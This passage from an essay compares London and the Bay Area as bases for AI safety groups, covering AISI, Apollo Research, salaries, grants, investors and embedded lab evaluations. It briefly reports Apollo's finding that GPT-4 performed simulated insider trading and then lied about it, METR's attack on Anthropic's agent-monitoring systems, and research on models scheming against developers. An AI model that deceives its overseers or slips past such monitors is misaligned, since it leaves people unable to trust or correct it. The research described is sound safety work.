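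The government badly needed these researchers. Ian Hogarth, the technology entrepreneur who chaired the taskforce, wrote in its second progress report that persuading leading AI researchers to join had been the hardest part of the job (Frontier AI Taskforce (2023)). He could not match the labs' pay, so he offered them a mission instead. Researchers at small nonprofits are easier to recruit this way, since many have already given up a lab salary.

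AISI is useful for a founder to have nearby, but it also hires founders' staff. Nearly all the published examples are of people moving into government, and few are of people leaving AISI for a small London organisation. Irving is leaving to start a nonprofit, but in the Bay Area. A founder who loses an engineer to AISI gains a contact there who can tell colleagues about the work of the founder's organisation. Apollo's leaders might think that a fair exchange, but a team of four like Leap Labs would probably rather keep the engineer.

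Technical advice is also more useful if someone in government can understand it. Hogarth measured his team's expertise by adding up its researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The total rose from three years in June 2023 to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. The measure is crude, because 15 people with ten years each would score the same as 150 beginners with one. AISI's *Fourth progress report* put the number of technical researchers at more than 30 by May 2024. If an independent group found a worrying behaviour in a model, people in Whitehall could now check the experiment.

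### Where London helped

Apollo's part in the Bletchley summit is the best-documented case. The taskforce had been working with Apollo on the risk of people losing control of AI systems, one of four subjects it planned to cover in ten-minute demonstrations for delegates. Apollo's researchers had tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would break the law under pressure. It consistently engaged in simulated insider trading and then lied about it, according to Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023). Leaders from governments and labs saw the results on 1 November, when Apollo was five months old.

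Organisations did not need to be based in London to form this sort of partnership. The taskforce's first partners, named seven weeks before Apollo, were mostly American and included ARC Evals, Redwood and the Center for AI Safety. Of the 11 partners at the end of October, only Apollo and two commercial AI firms, Faculty and Advai, had their main base in London. But ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so Hogarth's team had good reason to seek it out in Berkeley. Apollo had almost no record in the summer of 2023, and being close by probably mattered more to an organisation that officials had not yet heard of.

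Yarin Gal's appointment is a clearer example, though it involves a university. Gal became the taskforce's research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, where he led a machine-learning group. Oxford and London are close enough for one person to do both jobs, whereas a professor at Berkeley would have had to take leave or turn the job down.

The LISA residents who joined AISI are a third case. They already lived in London and worked among people who knew AISI's staff, so changing jobs was easy for them. Some would presumably have applied even if they had lived elsewhere, but anyone who couldn't move could only take a job nearby.

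### Apollo's advice to the taskforce

Other work with the government could have happened anywhere. On 11 October 2023, Apollo Research published *Recommendations for the next stages of the Frontier AI Taskforce*, advice it had already sent to the taskforce. Its main proposal was that the taskforce should gradually become a regulator. The taskforce would begin by coordinating the groups that test AI models and giving research grants to academics, nonprofits and companies. Ministers would then have a legal duty to respond to its technical advice, as they do to advice on climate targets. Later it would inspect the riskiest models, and eventually it might license the companies that build them.

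Apollo also wanted the taskforce to focus on national security. It suggested setting up a confidential process for stopping the publication of dangerous information, and making plans with the intelligence agencies for what to do if someone released a model illegally.

These proposals could have been emailed from anywhere. Apollo Research reported that in its first year it also answered formal requests for information from the American standards agency NIST, from Singapore and from a United Nations advisory body. It had no office near any of them.

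Living nearby didn't get Apollo its main proposal either. Three weeks later the technology secretary told a House of Lords committee that the new institute "is not a regulator itself" and would not determine government regulation (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The government did more of what Apollo wanted on security and grants. AISI now works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and funds outside research through the Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It is hard to credit Apollo with this, since the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was on the taskforce's advisory board a month before Apollo published anything.

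### How AISI's research reaches decisions

Irving's two accounts of working at AISI are the best public evidence that technical research there affects policy. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says he has often seen research inform important decisions in the British government and other governments. Besides the Seoul wording, his main example is AISI's testing of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. The results drew wide attention from the British government, other governments and outside researchers. He adds that much of the influence happens out of public view.

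Irving describes researchers running a test or working out an argument, then meeting with lawyers, policy staff and diplomats to decide what the government should do about it. AISI's leaders have regular access to very senior officials who want to understand AI. When a piece of research proves useful, those officials give the institute more freedom, which makes the next piece easier. Irving's job changed accordingly, from spending about four-fifths of his advisory time on safety cases at first to spending about the same share advising research teams across the institute by the end.

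Irving wrote both pieces partly to recruit people, so they are probably somewhat generous. Nobody outside government can check the examples he leaves out. The Seoul example is fairly specific and unlikely to be invented, but attention to the Mythos results does not show that they changed any official decision.

Irving's account also concerns people inside AISI. An Apollo researcher half an hour away doesn't attend those meetings unless invited. Independent groups can influence policy through AISI by supplying it with methods, results and staff, but this is weaker access than Irving had. Someone who wanted above all to influence the British government would have done better to apply for a job at AISI than to start an organisation nearby.

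### Whether influence in Britain is worth having

The British government may also be the wrong one to influence. OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to American federal law and Californian state law. In September 2025 California enacted a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Britain could set rules for models sold there, as the European Union has done. But a lab that disliked those rules could keep its newest model out of Britain and continue training it in California. On this view, a founder who wants binding rules should be in Washington or Sacramento.

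Google DeepMind is a partial exception because many of its researchers work in London, but its parent company is American too. AISI also can't order any lab to delay a release. If its testers find something alarming, they can tell the lab and ministers, but after that they depend on persuasion.

The usual reply is that Britain has achieved a lot by persuasion. In June 2023 Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI promised the taskforce early access to their models, which Hogarth called a world first. In late October his team was still working with the companies to secure that access, but AISI now tests leading models before and after release. It has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and the government has signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, that commit them to work with the institute. AISI added Microsoft in May 2026. In October, Carrillo (2026) reported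 in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* that the institute had confirmed it would run more pre-release tests with developers including OpenAI.

Britain also used the summits to get promises from other countries and companies. Before the Bletchley summit, British officials pressed the leading labs to publish their safety policies. At the summit, 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain then co-hosted the Seoul summit, where 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. AISI also runs the secretariat for an international scientific review of AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from 30 countries, according to AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*.

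All the companies' promises are voluntary, and a lab under commercial pressure could break them. Still, AISI, unlike a legislator in Sacramento, can find a dangerous ability in a model before its release, so the lab can strengthen its safeguards first. For someone who believes that the next few years matter most, this early testing may be worth more than a law that takes three years to pass.

The reply doesn't fully support founding an organisation in London, though. The labs gave AISI early access, and an independent group doesn't share that access just by being in the same city. It has to win a contract from AISI or make its own arrangement with a lab, as Apollo did with OpenAI. The benefits of British influence are also largely international, so a nonprofit in Berkeley gains as much from the Seoul Commitments as one in Shoreditch.

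Apollo's leaders worked with both the British and American governments rather than choosing between them. In their first year they partnered with the British institute, joined the consortium around its American counterpart and travelled to Washington to meet congressional staff. In London they could start with a friendly government and show the work they did for it to less familiar ones.

### Nvidia's computing time

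In October 2026 Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips used for AI, gave safety researchers a new reason to be in Britain. It promised $50 million of computing power a year for five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Researchers will get access to computers in British data centres but no cash (Koopman, 2026, *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*), so organisations will still have to find money for salaries elsewhere.

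This is a lot of computing for a field of small organisations. If an hour on a high-end AI chip costs $2.50, $50 million buys 20 million hours a year, enough to run about 2,300 chips constantly. One per cent of that would give a group about 23 chips all year, which is too few to train a frontier model but plenty for many experiments on how existing models behave.

It isn't clear whether an organisation like Apollo can have any of Nvidia's support. Nvidia has named only academic recipients: Imperial College London, which will work on safety engineering and robotics, and two research labs, BOLD and SOFAIR, which Oxford and University College London lead. However, webindia123's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) reports that most of the support is for the wider AI research community, which could easily include independent nonprofits but could also mean other universities.

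The details that would settle the question were still missing in mid-October. Nvidia plans to provide the computing through British cloud companies, but EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reported that neither the companies nor the terms were final. None of the coverage describes a way for outsiders to apply. Nvidia also plans to buy stakes in five British start-ups, but none is an AI safety organisation, and they work on things like drug discovery and quantum computing.

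Public computing schemes show that wider access is possible. UKRI, the government's research funding agency, has offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours per project on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Researchers from industry and "other organisations" could apply, as well as academics. But the offer was for subjects such as nuclear fusion and medical research, so a safety group would have struggled to make its work fit. Nvidia's pledge does cover AI safety, but it is not yet clear who will be eligible.

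Independent evaluators might also hesitate to rely on Nvidia's gift. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Koopman that people who work mainly with one company's tools may produce safety benchmarks that reflect those tools. He wanted AISI and its parent ministry to insist on open publication. Nvidia also sells chips to the labs whose models these researchers would test. An organisation that markets itself as independent would have to explain the gift to its clients.

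The pledge came too late to influence any of the founders in the London cluster, and it covers all of Britain, so a group in Edinburgh would have the same claim as one in London. For now, the easiest way to get access to the computers is probably through a university. LISA has housed researchers affiliated with Oxford and Imperial, and people like them may be able to use the computers for joint projects with the small organisations in the same building.

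## Salaries, rents and investors

Being in London could lower an organisation's spending, but it could also make money harder to raise. The founders in the London cluster did not give cost as a reason for being there. Apollo Research came close in the summer of 2023, when it told donors in *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, an appeal on the funding site Manifund, that it was much cheaper to run than other AI safety labs.

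### Pay for the same job

Eremin (2026), in *Take it from an AI founder, London is where it's at*, quoted figures from the jobs site Indeed showing that the average AI engineer earns just over £158,000 in San Francisco and £83,000 in London. Eremin is moving the headquarters of his software company, Bluedot (unrelated to BlueDot Impact), from the US to Britain, so he had a reason to argue for London. The averages also cover different mixes of jobs, because San Francisco has more of the senior posts at very rich companies, and a small nonprofit would not have been hiring for those.

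Employers who advertise the same job in both places give a fairer comparison. In December 2025, MATS offered a Senior Research Manager $160,000 to $200,000 in Berkeley or £105,000 to £130,000 in London. By October 2026, it also listed a range for each city for the more junior Research Manager post. Apollo Research has done the same since it opened in San Francisco, including in an advertisement for a security engineer and a research scientist listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

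The table converts the London salaries at $1.30 to the pound. Sterling was just above that rate, at a twelve-month low, on 2 December 2026, according to Currency News' *Pound Sterling to Dollar Forecast* (2026).

| Job | Bay Area salary | London salary | London salary in dollars | London as a share of Bay Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS senior research manager, 2025 | $160,000–200,000 | £105,000–130,000 | $136,500–169,000 | About 85% |
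| MATS research manager, 2026 | $130,000–180,000 | £85,000–130,000 | $110,500–169,000 | 85–94% |
| Apollo research scientist, 2026 | $204,000–385,000 | £136,000–258,000 | $176,800–335,400 | 87% |
| Apollo security engineer, 2026 | $214,000–280,000 | £144,000–188,000 | $187,200–244,400 | 87% |

So London pay is roughly 13 to 15 per cent lower for most of these jobs, a much smaller gap than Eremin's figure of half. The gap may be closing for senior staff. In October 2026 MATS would pay an exceptional senior hire up to $200,000 in Berkeley or £150,000 ($195,000) in London. Its London maximum had been £130,000 ten months earlier.

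Apollo Research's London salaries have risen as well. In October 2025 the company offered researchers £100,000 to £200,000. A mid-2026 advertisement gave the same range for a job in either London or San Francisco, so for a while the company published no pay difference between the cities. The later research scientist post starts 36 per cent higher in London than the 2025 one did. The two jobs aren't identical, but they would attract many of the same applicants, and the American labs in London are bidding for those applicants too.

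### How long two million dollars lasts

The next table assumes that a new organisation receives $2 million from a donor and immediately hires ten people. Each earns the midpoint of MATS's 2025 salary range for a senior research manager. Payroll taxes follow the 2026 rules, while the figures for pensions, insurance, desks and computing are rough assumptions. The table excludes travel, lawyers and visas.

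| Yearly cost per person | Berkeley | London | London in dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary | $180,000 | £117,500 | $152,750 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $13,770 | £16,875 | $21,940 |
| Pension at 3% of salary | $5,400 | £3,525 | $4,580 |
| Health insurance | $12,000 | £1,500 | $1,950 |
| Desk | $10,000 | £8,000 | $10,400 |
| Computing | $20,000 | Priced in dollars | $20,000 |
| Total | $241,170 | | $211,620 |

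In Berkeley, ten people would cost $2.41 million a year, and the money would last just under ten months. In London, they would cost $2.12 million a year, and the money would last a little over eleven months, about six weeks longer.

That isn't much, but it comes at a useful time. Apollo told donors in 2023 that more than ten months of funding would make planning easier and help it recruit experienced people, who are often reluctant to join an organisation that might soon close.

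Lower salaries account for almost all of the saving. British employers pay National Insurance, the main payroll tax, at 15 per cent on the part of each salary above £5,000, about twice the American rate of 7.65 per cent. But health insurance costs American employers more, because it provides their employees' main cover, while in Britain everyone can use the National Health Service and private cover is a perk. In this budget, the extra tax in London and the extra insurance in Berkeley nearly cancel out, though they wouldn't for a team with children. If all ten people in Berkeley needed family cover at about $27,000 each, the money would run out two and a half weeks sooner.

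London's advantage shrinks as pay rises, because British employers owe National Insurance without any ceiling, while American employers owe no Social Security contributions, which make up most of their payroll tax, on pay above $184,500. At the middle of Apollo's current range for research scientists, and with the other assumptions unchanged, $2 million would last ten people about 6.6 months in San Francisco and 7.2 months in London, a difference of only about two and a half weeks.

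Computing also makes the saving a smaller share of the budget, because it costs about the same in both cities. A researcher in Shoreditch can rent chips in a Texas data centre as easily as one in Berkeley can, and the price is usually in dollars. With $100,000 of computing per person instead of $20,000, the London team's money would last just over eight months and the Berkeley team's about seven and a half. An organisation that mostly pays people to think and write saves a larger share of its budget by being in London than one that trains models.

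### The pound

Many London organisations raise dollars and pay their staff in pounds, so a stronger pound makes a grant run out sooner even if nobody gets a raise. Banks' forecasts for the pound differ widely. Currency News' *Pound to Dollar Week Ahead Forecast* (2026) reported that Danske Bank expected the pound to fall to $1.26, while Bank of America forecast $1.40 at the end of 2027 and $1.50 a year later.

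| Dollars per pound | Months that $2 million lasts ten people in London | Months in Berkeley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.26 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| 1.30 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| 1.40 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| 1.50 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

London's advantage disappears at an exchange rate of $1.50 to the pound. Apollo's salary ranges imply almost the same rate. In both of its advertisements, the San Francisco salary in dollars is about 1.5 times the London salary in pounds, so at $1.50 a researcher's salary would cost the company about the same in either office.

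A founder can avoid some of this risk by converting a grant into pounds when it arrives, or by asking for the grant in pounds. Open Philanthropy granted LISA £640,000 over two years, which cost the donor about $821,000, or $1.28 to the pound. Because the grant was set in pounds, any change in the exchange rate before the conversion would have changed the donor's cost and not the amount LISA received.

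### Apollo's costs in 2023

The saving looks bigger in Apollo's early figures. Apollo put the full yearly cost of a new researcher in London at $150,000 to $250,000, including benefits, visa sponsorship, computing and overheads, and used $200,000 for planning. At that rate, $2 million would fund ten people for a year. Apollo added that many technical jobs at Bay Area safety organisations started above $200,000 in salary alone. With overheads like those in the budget above, $2 million would fund ten people on that pay for about nine months.

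But London explains only part of this three-month difference. Apollo was short of money, and its researchers had accepted large pay cuts. It told donors that an engineer at Anthropic's London office earned £250,000 to £420,000 before shares. Even the bottom of that range was more than the total cost of employing most Apollo staff. In 2023, then, a London engineer's pay depended far more on the type of employer than on whether the job was in London or Berkeley. If the same researchers had been willing to take the same pay cut in California, much of the difference would have disappeared, though many of them couldn't have worked there.

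Engineers generally earn less in Berlin and Paris than in London, so a founder who cared mostly about making a grant last had better options elsewhere in Europe.

### Rising demand for offices

AI companies took 565,000 square feet of office space in London in the first four months of 2026, with another 288,000 under offer, according to The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London, and squeezing its startups*. They took 211,000 square feet in all of 2025 and 130,000 in 2024.

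AI firms took more than 700,000 square feet of London office space in the first half of 2026, according to a report by the property company JLL, cited in *AI firms double London office space as tech boom fuels property demand* (Koopman, 2026). In the second quarter, they accounted for as much as a third of all office space taken in central London. If JLL's counting method matches the one behind the earlier figures, the pace slowed in May and June but stayed far above the 2025 rate.

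A few very large leases make up much of the total. Anthropic took about 158,500 square feet and OpenAI about 95,500, which together would be over a third of the half-year figure. A ten-person nonprofit needs perhaps 1,000 square feet and doesn't have to be in King's Cross. MATS is at Old Street, and Apollo has shared a building with LISA.

A sharp rise in rents alone would have little effect on how long the money lasts. In the budget above, a desk is about 5 per cent of what each person costs in London, so if rents went up by a fifth, the $2 million would run out three or four days earlier. A 5 per cent pay rise, which a small organisation might need to offer to keep someone from leaving for Anthropic, would cost about four times as much as that rent increase.

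LISA also helps protect small organisations from commercial rents. At £8,000 a desk, Open Philanthropy's grant would pay for 40 desks for two years, more than most organisations in the London cluster would need for all their staff. The centre has other costs, such as food and staff, but the grant probably helped it charge some members less than a commercial landlord would.

### Why Conjecture took venture capital

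Low costs don't help a founder who can't raise money, and a common complaint about London is that it has fewer venture capital investors than Silicon Valley and that they write smaller cheques for risky ideas. Conjecture is a good test of this complaint because it needed a lot of money very early, and it turned to Silicon Valley investors.

Leahy explained the choice in adamShimi's question thread, after Ethan Perez pointed out that plenty of philanthropic money seemed to be available. Leahy said grant-makers were good at small and medium-sized awards but generally hadn't wanted to give roughly eight-figure sums to an unproven team with unusual research plans. The Future Fund, a new and generous charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, didn't exist when Conjecture started. (It collapsed with the exchange later in 2022.) Some of the founders had expected venture capitalists to impose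 more conditions than they did.

He also wanted to "scale to a billion dollars as fast as possible" while the founders kept as much control as they could. He thought AI might advance too quickly for a slower approach, and said that with more time, or with more demanding investors, Conjecture might have taken a different approach. If Open Philanthropy and FTX had offered $200 million a year for alignment research, Conjecture would have changed its strategy.

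So the shortage Leahy described was of large grants. His explanation doesn't involve British venture capital, and a founder in Berkeley with the same unusual plans would have dealt with the same grant-makers.

Conjecture's later accounts show that its cash fell by nearly £4.9 million during 2024, or more than £200,000 per employee. At that rate, the cash it had left at the end of the year would have lasted about seven months. Conjecture carried on into 2026, so it must have cut its spending or found more money. It is unclear whether being based in California would have brought in another large investment. Investors had already backed it once from a distance, and by then they had two years of results to judge it on.

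Founders who raise venture capital can also lose the control that Leahy wanted to keep. Eremin quoted data from Carta, which manages share registers, showing that the median founding team owns 56.2 per cent of its company after the first proper investment round, 36.1 per cent after the second and 23 per cent after the third. Founders who worry that investors might push a safety company towards more profitable work therefore have a reason to raise less. Lower costs make that easier, but on the figures above London isn't much cheaper than the Bay Area.

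### Grants from San Francisco

Apollo and LISA relied on grants, and their largest known donor, Open Philanthropy, was in San Francisco. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records a grant of $1,535,480 for start-up costs in June 2023, the month after Apollo announced itself. Open Philanthropy later gave Apollo another $2,178,700. Including its funding for LISA, it gave the two London organisations over $4.5 million.

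Apollo also had about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety donor, and less than $200,000 from others. Together, these funds were enough to support its existing team for roughly a year. Apollo believed it could usefully have spent $5 million to $7 million in that first year.

Bay Area organisations had started with more money than Apollo. Apollo told its donors that Redwood Research had begun with $10 million and received another $10 million a year later, and that another alignment nonprofit had started with $14.5 million. Apollo's London location may explain the gap, but timing could also explain it. Redwood started when funding for AI safety was unusually plentiful, while Apollo started after FTX's collapse had removed one of the field's biggest donors. Both of the better-funded organisations also aimed to match pay at large technology companies, which Apollo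 did not aim to do.

The comments under Apollo's appeal show how its founders reached American donors without living near them. Evan Hubinger, who chose to give Apollo $100,000 of Manifund's money, was confident in Marius Hobbhahn because he had mentored him at MATS. Tristan Hume coordinated with Hubinger so that together they would give Apollo $300,000. Hume knew the team's published research and saw London as an advantage because Apollo could hire "underutilized talent that would have trouble getting a U.S. visa" there.

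This is quite good evidence, from a donor at the time of the decision, that a London address didn't put off every funder. But the sample is small and includes only people who said yes. Someone who had decided against Apollo because they couldn't easily visit its office would have had little reason to comment.

Apollo said several donors seemed to have held back grants because each expected another to pay. Marcus Abramovitch, who was enthusiastic about the organisation, couldn't understand why Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund hadn't funded it in full. Living in Berkeley might have helped Hobbhahn sort this out with donors in person. But it would also have raised the cost per employee, which Abramovitch already found high compared with other projects on the site, many of which were run by lone researchers.

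### Apollo starts selling software

Apollo had planned to become a company almost from the start. In the 2023 appeal it expected to become a public benefit corporation within a year, partly to grow faster and partly in case philanthropy fell short. Abramovitch said he would rather it became a nonprofit. The change to a public benefit corporation took about two and a half years.

Apollo Research raised seed funding from a group led by the venture capital firm 50Y to pay for its agent-monitoring software. More investors wanted to take part than the round had room for. Apollo's new company bought the intellectual property in its research from the old nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer.

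It also tried to limit what investors could make it do. The board began with three seats and can grow to six. The third and sixth are for "mission directors", who are independent of both the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo took the first of these seats. One mission director on a board of three can object but can't outvote the other two, so the arrangement depends a good deal on who holds the remaining seats.

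Apollo now gets money from both donors and investors, and they affect its choice of location differently. Philanthropy still pays for its governance work and some of its research, and a paper on deceptive AI is equally useful to a donor wherever Apollo writes it. The investors need the product to sell, and its first intended customers are companies that build or use the most advanced AI agents, many of which are in the Bay Area. This may explain the small office that Apollo opened there in 2026, although the company continued to recruit for both research and monitoring in both cities.

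Selling software also lets Apollo offer staff equity, which it could not do in its old charitable form. Its security engineer gets equity as well as a salary. For a researcher choosing between Apollo and a lab, shares that might become valuable make up for some of the gap in pay. Offering equity works equally well in London and San Francisco, and may help Apollo hire in London more than the modest difference in costs does.

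### When investors want a move

No London AI safety founder seems to have said publicly that an investor demanded that they move. Conjecture stayed in London, and Apollo took money from 50Y while keeping most of its staff in Europe. The Silicon Valley firm Sequoia Capital invested in Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's new AI company in London, through two partners in San Francisco, according to 凤凰网's *红杉资本关闭伦敦办公室撤离欧洲，称无需本地存在* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

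Silver was already famous, so his experience may not apply to a 27-year-old with a research agenda. Investors will fly across an ocean to back a founder they are afraid of missing, or invest without visiting. They are less likely to do either for a founder nobody has recommended.

Investors more often care where a company is registered than where its founder lives. Eremin's company registered its headquarters in the US after he took part in a founders' programme in San Francisco in 2021, and Leap Labs was an American company that did some of its work in London. Registering in the US means paying lawyers and doing some extra accounting, but the founder doesn't have to move.

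Pressure to move staff to the US tends to come later, when a company needs American customers and much more money. *Sequoia's London Exit Not a Sign US Investors Are Souring on Europe* (Krudy) gives the example of Gravitee, which helps businesses manage and secure their AI agents. It began in France, moved to the US in 2024, raised $60 million the following year and now wants another $150 million. Its chief executive, Rory Blundell, said Europe has that kind of capital but companies like his can't easily get it. He wanted investors who would "swing for the fences", and found many in America.

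Gravitee's business is fairly close to Apollo's new product. If Apollo's software sells well, its leaders could face the same decision within a few years. A group funded by research grants of $1 million or $2 million won't face it, because it has nothing to sell and doesn't need $150 million.

### Investors leaving London, and American money arriving

Sequoia announced on 4 November 2026 that it was closing its London office after six years. It praised the team but said it didn't need a local presence and could support European companies from California. *‘We simply don’t see the need’* (Dina, 2026) explains that the closure was part of a larger reorganisation. Sequoia also shut two programmes for young companies, merged its investment teams and announced about $10 billion of new funds.

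Luciana Lixandru, Sequoia's first partner in Europe, turned down a move to San Francisco because her family and the work she wanted to do were in Europe. She will remain a partner and invest her own money in European founders. Julien Bek is also staying in Europe, while Anas Biad is moving to San Francisco. Founders in London can therefore still meet some of these investors, though Lixandru has less money to invest than Sequoia does.

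Two other large American investors had already left London: Coatue in 2024 and Andreessen Horowitz in 2025. The timing is bad for AI safety in the city, since Apollo and others are only now starting to look like companies that such firms might back. But when Conjecture first raised money, Sequoia had been in London for only a year or two, and Conjecture raised the money in Silicon Valley anyway.

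Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, started the investment firm Plural with Taavet Hinrikus in 2021. City AM's *AI Security Institute chair moves investment firm away from UK* reports that Plural has moved its headquarters from London to Estonia, and that an Estonian company now owns its British management business. Plural said it wanted efficiency and flexibility. The move doesn't necessarily mean that Plural's partners have left Britain or stopped investing there, but it is awkward for a government that wants technology investors to stay.

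The figures on business owners are larger but even less relevant to AI safety. Eremin cites an analysis by the wealth manager Rathbones, which found that almost 6,000 owners of high-growth businesses left Britain between January 2024 and January 2026, while 3,182 arrived, a net loss of 2,758. Britain raised taxes on wealthy residents during this period, and the owner of a valuable company has more to lose from that than the founder of a nonprofit on a grant. An owner can also emigrate without moving the company or its employees.

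British start-ups raised $23.7 billion in venture capital in 2025, a third more than in 2024, and London accounted for almost three-quarters of it, according to Koopman (2026), in *Sequoia scraps London office as UK employees face axe*. Krudy reports that European start-ups had raised $58.7 billion by November 2026. AI companies received 68 per cent of this, and American firms provided 70 per cent. If the 70 per cent figure counts the full value of every deal an American firm joined, as such statistics often do, the true American share is smaller, though still large, and most of these investors live outside Europe.

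Some American investors have reached the opposite conclusion to Sequoia's. Brighton Park Capital, a New York firm, opened a London office in 2025 because it had been missing European deals without anyone there to find them. Brighton Park and the other firms Krudy names mostly back businesses with products and customers, such as a company that automates property checks. A small specialist fund like the ones behind Apollo is probably more useful to an AI safety founder than Brighton Park or Sequoia.

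For a product company, therefore, London's own venture capital matters less than whether Americans keep investing from a distance. They were doing so on a large scale in 2026, but that could change quickly. In the week of Krudy's article, the technology-heavy Nasdaq share index fell by more than 5 per cent in a day as investors worried that AI companies were overvalued. A long slump would make money scarce in Berkeley too, but investors with less to spend might fund nearby companies first.

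## Distance from the American labs

American investors have been willing to fund London companies from a distance, but the strongest argument against London is that American labs are warier of letting outsiders study their unreleased models remotely. OpenAI and Anthropic decide in San Francisco what to train, how to use it inside the company and when to release it. Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, works about an hour's drive south of the city.

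Outsiders can study an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and developers are more likely to agree to people they already know. Someone in Berkeley can have lunch with a lab's safety researchers most weeks, while someone in London has to plan a trip. New laws may do little to change this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites an Illinois law that requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the developers still choose whom to hire.

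Events in 2026 fit the argument. Labs began trying embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a lab, usually in its offices, with access to its systems, documents and staff. In March, one person from METR, which is based in Berkeley, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, also based in Berkeley, worked inside OpenAI. Apollo followed in November, as one of four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The other three, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, were all based in the Bay Area, and by then Apollo also had an office in San Francisco.

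Four organisations is a small sample, though. METR also had more experience than Apollo in testing the labs' models, which could explain its earlier invitations just as well as its location does.

### Time zones

London is usually eight hours ahead of San Francisco, five ahead of Washington and one behind Berlin. The table shows how much of the working day each pair of cities shares.

| Cities | Time difference | Shared hours if both work 9 to 5 | Shared hours if both work 9 to 6 |
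| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London and San Francisco | 8 hours | None | 1 |
| London and Washington | 5 hours | 3 | 4 |
| London and Berlin | 1 hour | 7 | 8 |
| San Francisco and Washington | 3 hours | 5 | 6 |
| San Francisco and Berlin | 9 hours | None | None |

(Britain and the US change their clocks on different dates, so for about four weeks a year London is only seven hours ahead of San Francisco and gains an hour.)

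The eight-hour time difference is useful for some jobs. Suppose a lab in San Francisco gives a London team access to a new model at 5 p.m., which is 1 a.m. in London. The London team can work from nine to five and send its results by 9 a.m. San Francisco time, when a team in Berkeley would only be starting.

Testing an American lab's model from London works much less well when the team has questions. If the team loses access to the model at 10 a.m., it is 2 a.m. in San Francisco, and the team may have to wait seven hours for help. Suppose the lab has allowed five working days for the test, and an odd result takes three rounds to sort out, each needing an explanation from the lab and a few hours of new experiments. That might take a day and a half in Berkeley but could easily take three of the five days in London.

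Staff can shift their hours. A Londoner who works from 11 to 7 shares two hours with San Francisco, enough for a daily meeting and some follow-up. This is tolerable for a few weeks before a model's release, but a parent who wants to be home for dinner might not accept it permanently. An organisation with an office in each city can do better by having one team hand over to the other, which keeps an experiment or investigation going for 16 hours a day.

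London's working hours overlap much more with Washington's than with California's. A London policy team can speak to officials in Brussels or Berlin all morning and to congressional staff from two o'clock, while a Californian has to call Berlin before 8 a.m. to reach anyone in office hours. This is an advantage over the Bay Area for anyone who works with several governments, though none of the founders mentioned it. London has little such advantage over other European cities, since a team in Berlin shares only one hour less with Washington than a team in London does.

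### What needs physical closeness

Until recently, even testing unreleased models didn't require much travel. Most outside evaluators sent their questions to a model over the internet, through an interface that the lab controlled, which they could do equally well from London. While Apollo was still almost entirely a London organisation, it worked more closely with OpenAI than this, despite an eight-hour time difference. Together they stress-tested training methods meant to stop models from scheming, which means covertly working against their developers.

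Distance is a bigger problem when a lab doesn't want material to leave its building. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company can give outsiders access to more sensitive systems if they work under its physical security controls. They also expect onsite evaluators to understand the organisation better and get quicker answers from staff. For these reasons, they recommend that embedded evaluators work onsite, though they could in theory work remotely, as some employees do.

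In May 2026 Apollo Research said that testing finished models had become its second priority, behind finding out whether and how scheming will arise in future systems. It wants to know, for example, whether scheming gets worse as a lab trains a model on longer tasks. Researchers can study some of this on small or open models, but to check it on a frontier model they need copies saved during training, which only the lab has.

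Selling to technology companies is also harder from a distance. Apollo's product, Watcher, blocks or reviews the actions of AI agents that write code, and the company uses customer feedback to improve it. A video call is good enough for a demonstration, but if a customer's agent starts leaking passwords at 2 p.m. in San Francisco, the customer will want an engineer's help immediately, when it is 10 p.m. in London.

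Informal news is harder to assess. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of outside researchers' conversations with a lab's employees, "They tell you what you're missing." An evaluator who hears early that a lab is worried about some new behaviour can start designing a test for it.

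Much AI safety work doesn't require being near the American labs. Theorists mostly need other theorists. Anyone can download an open model, so a researcher in London can work on the same files as one in Berkeley. Software is also easy to share over a distance. In November 2024 Apollo adopted Inspect, AISI's free toolkit for testing models, and said it would contribute features, according to Apollo Research's *Our blog*. Apollo was half an hour from Inspect's developers, but a group in California could have done the same. San Francisco is clearly the worse place only for work on British and European policy.

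Online teaching ought to belong on this list too, which makes BlueDot's move to San Francisco rather surprising.

### Apollo's two American offices

Apollo is the best test of the argument because it began with almost everyone in London, worked closely with American labs, and then opened offices in the US. Its San Francisco office had three people in May 2026, and Apollo wanted at least ten there by the end of the year. It was recruiting researchers there, so the office was not only for sales.

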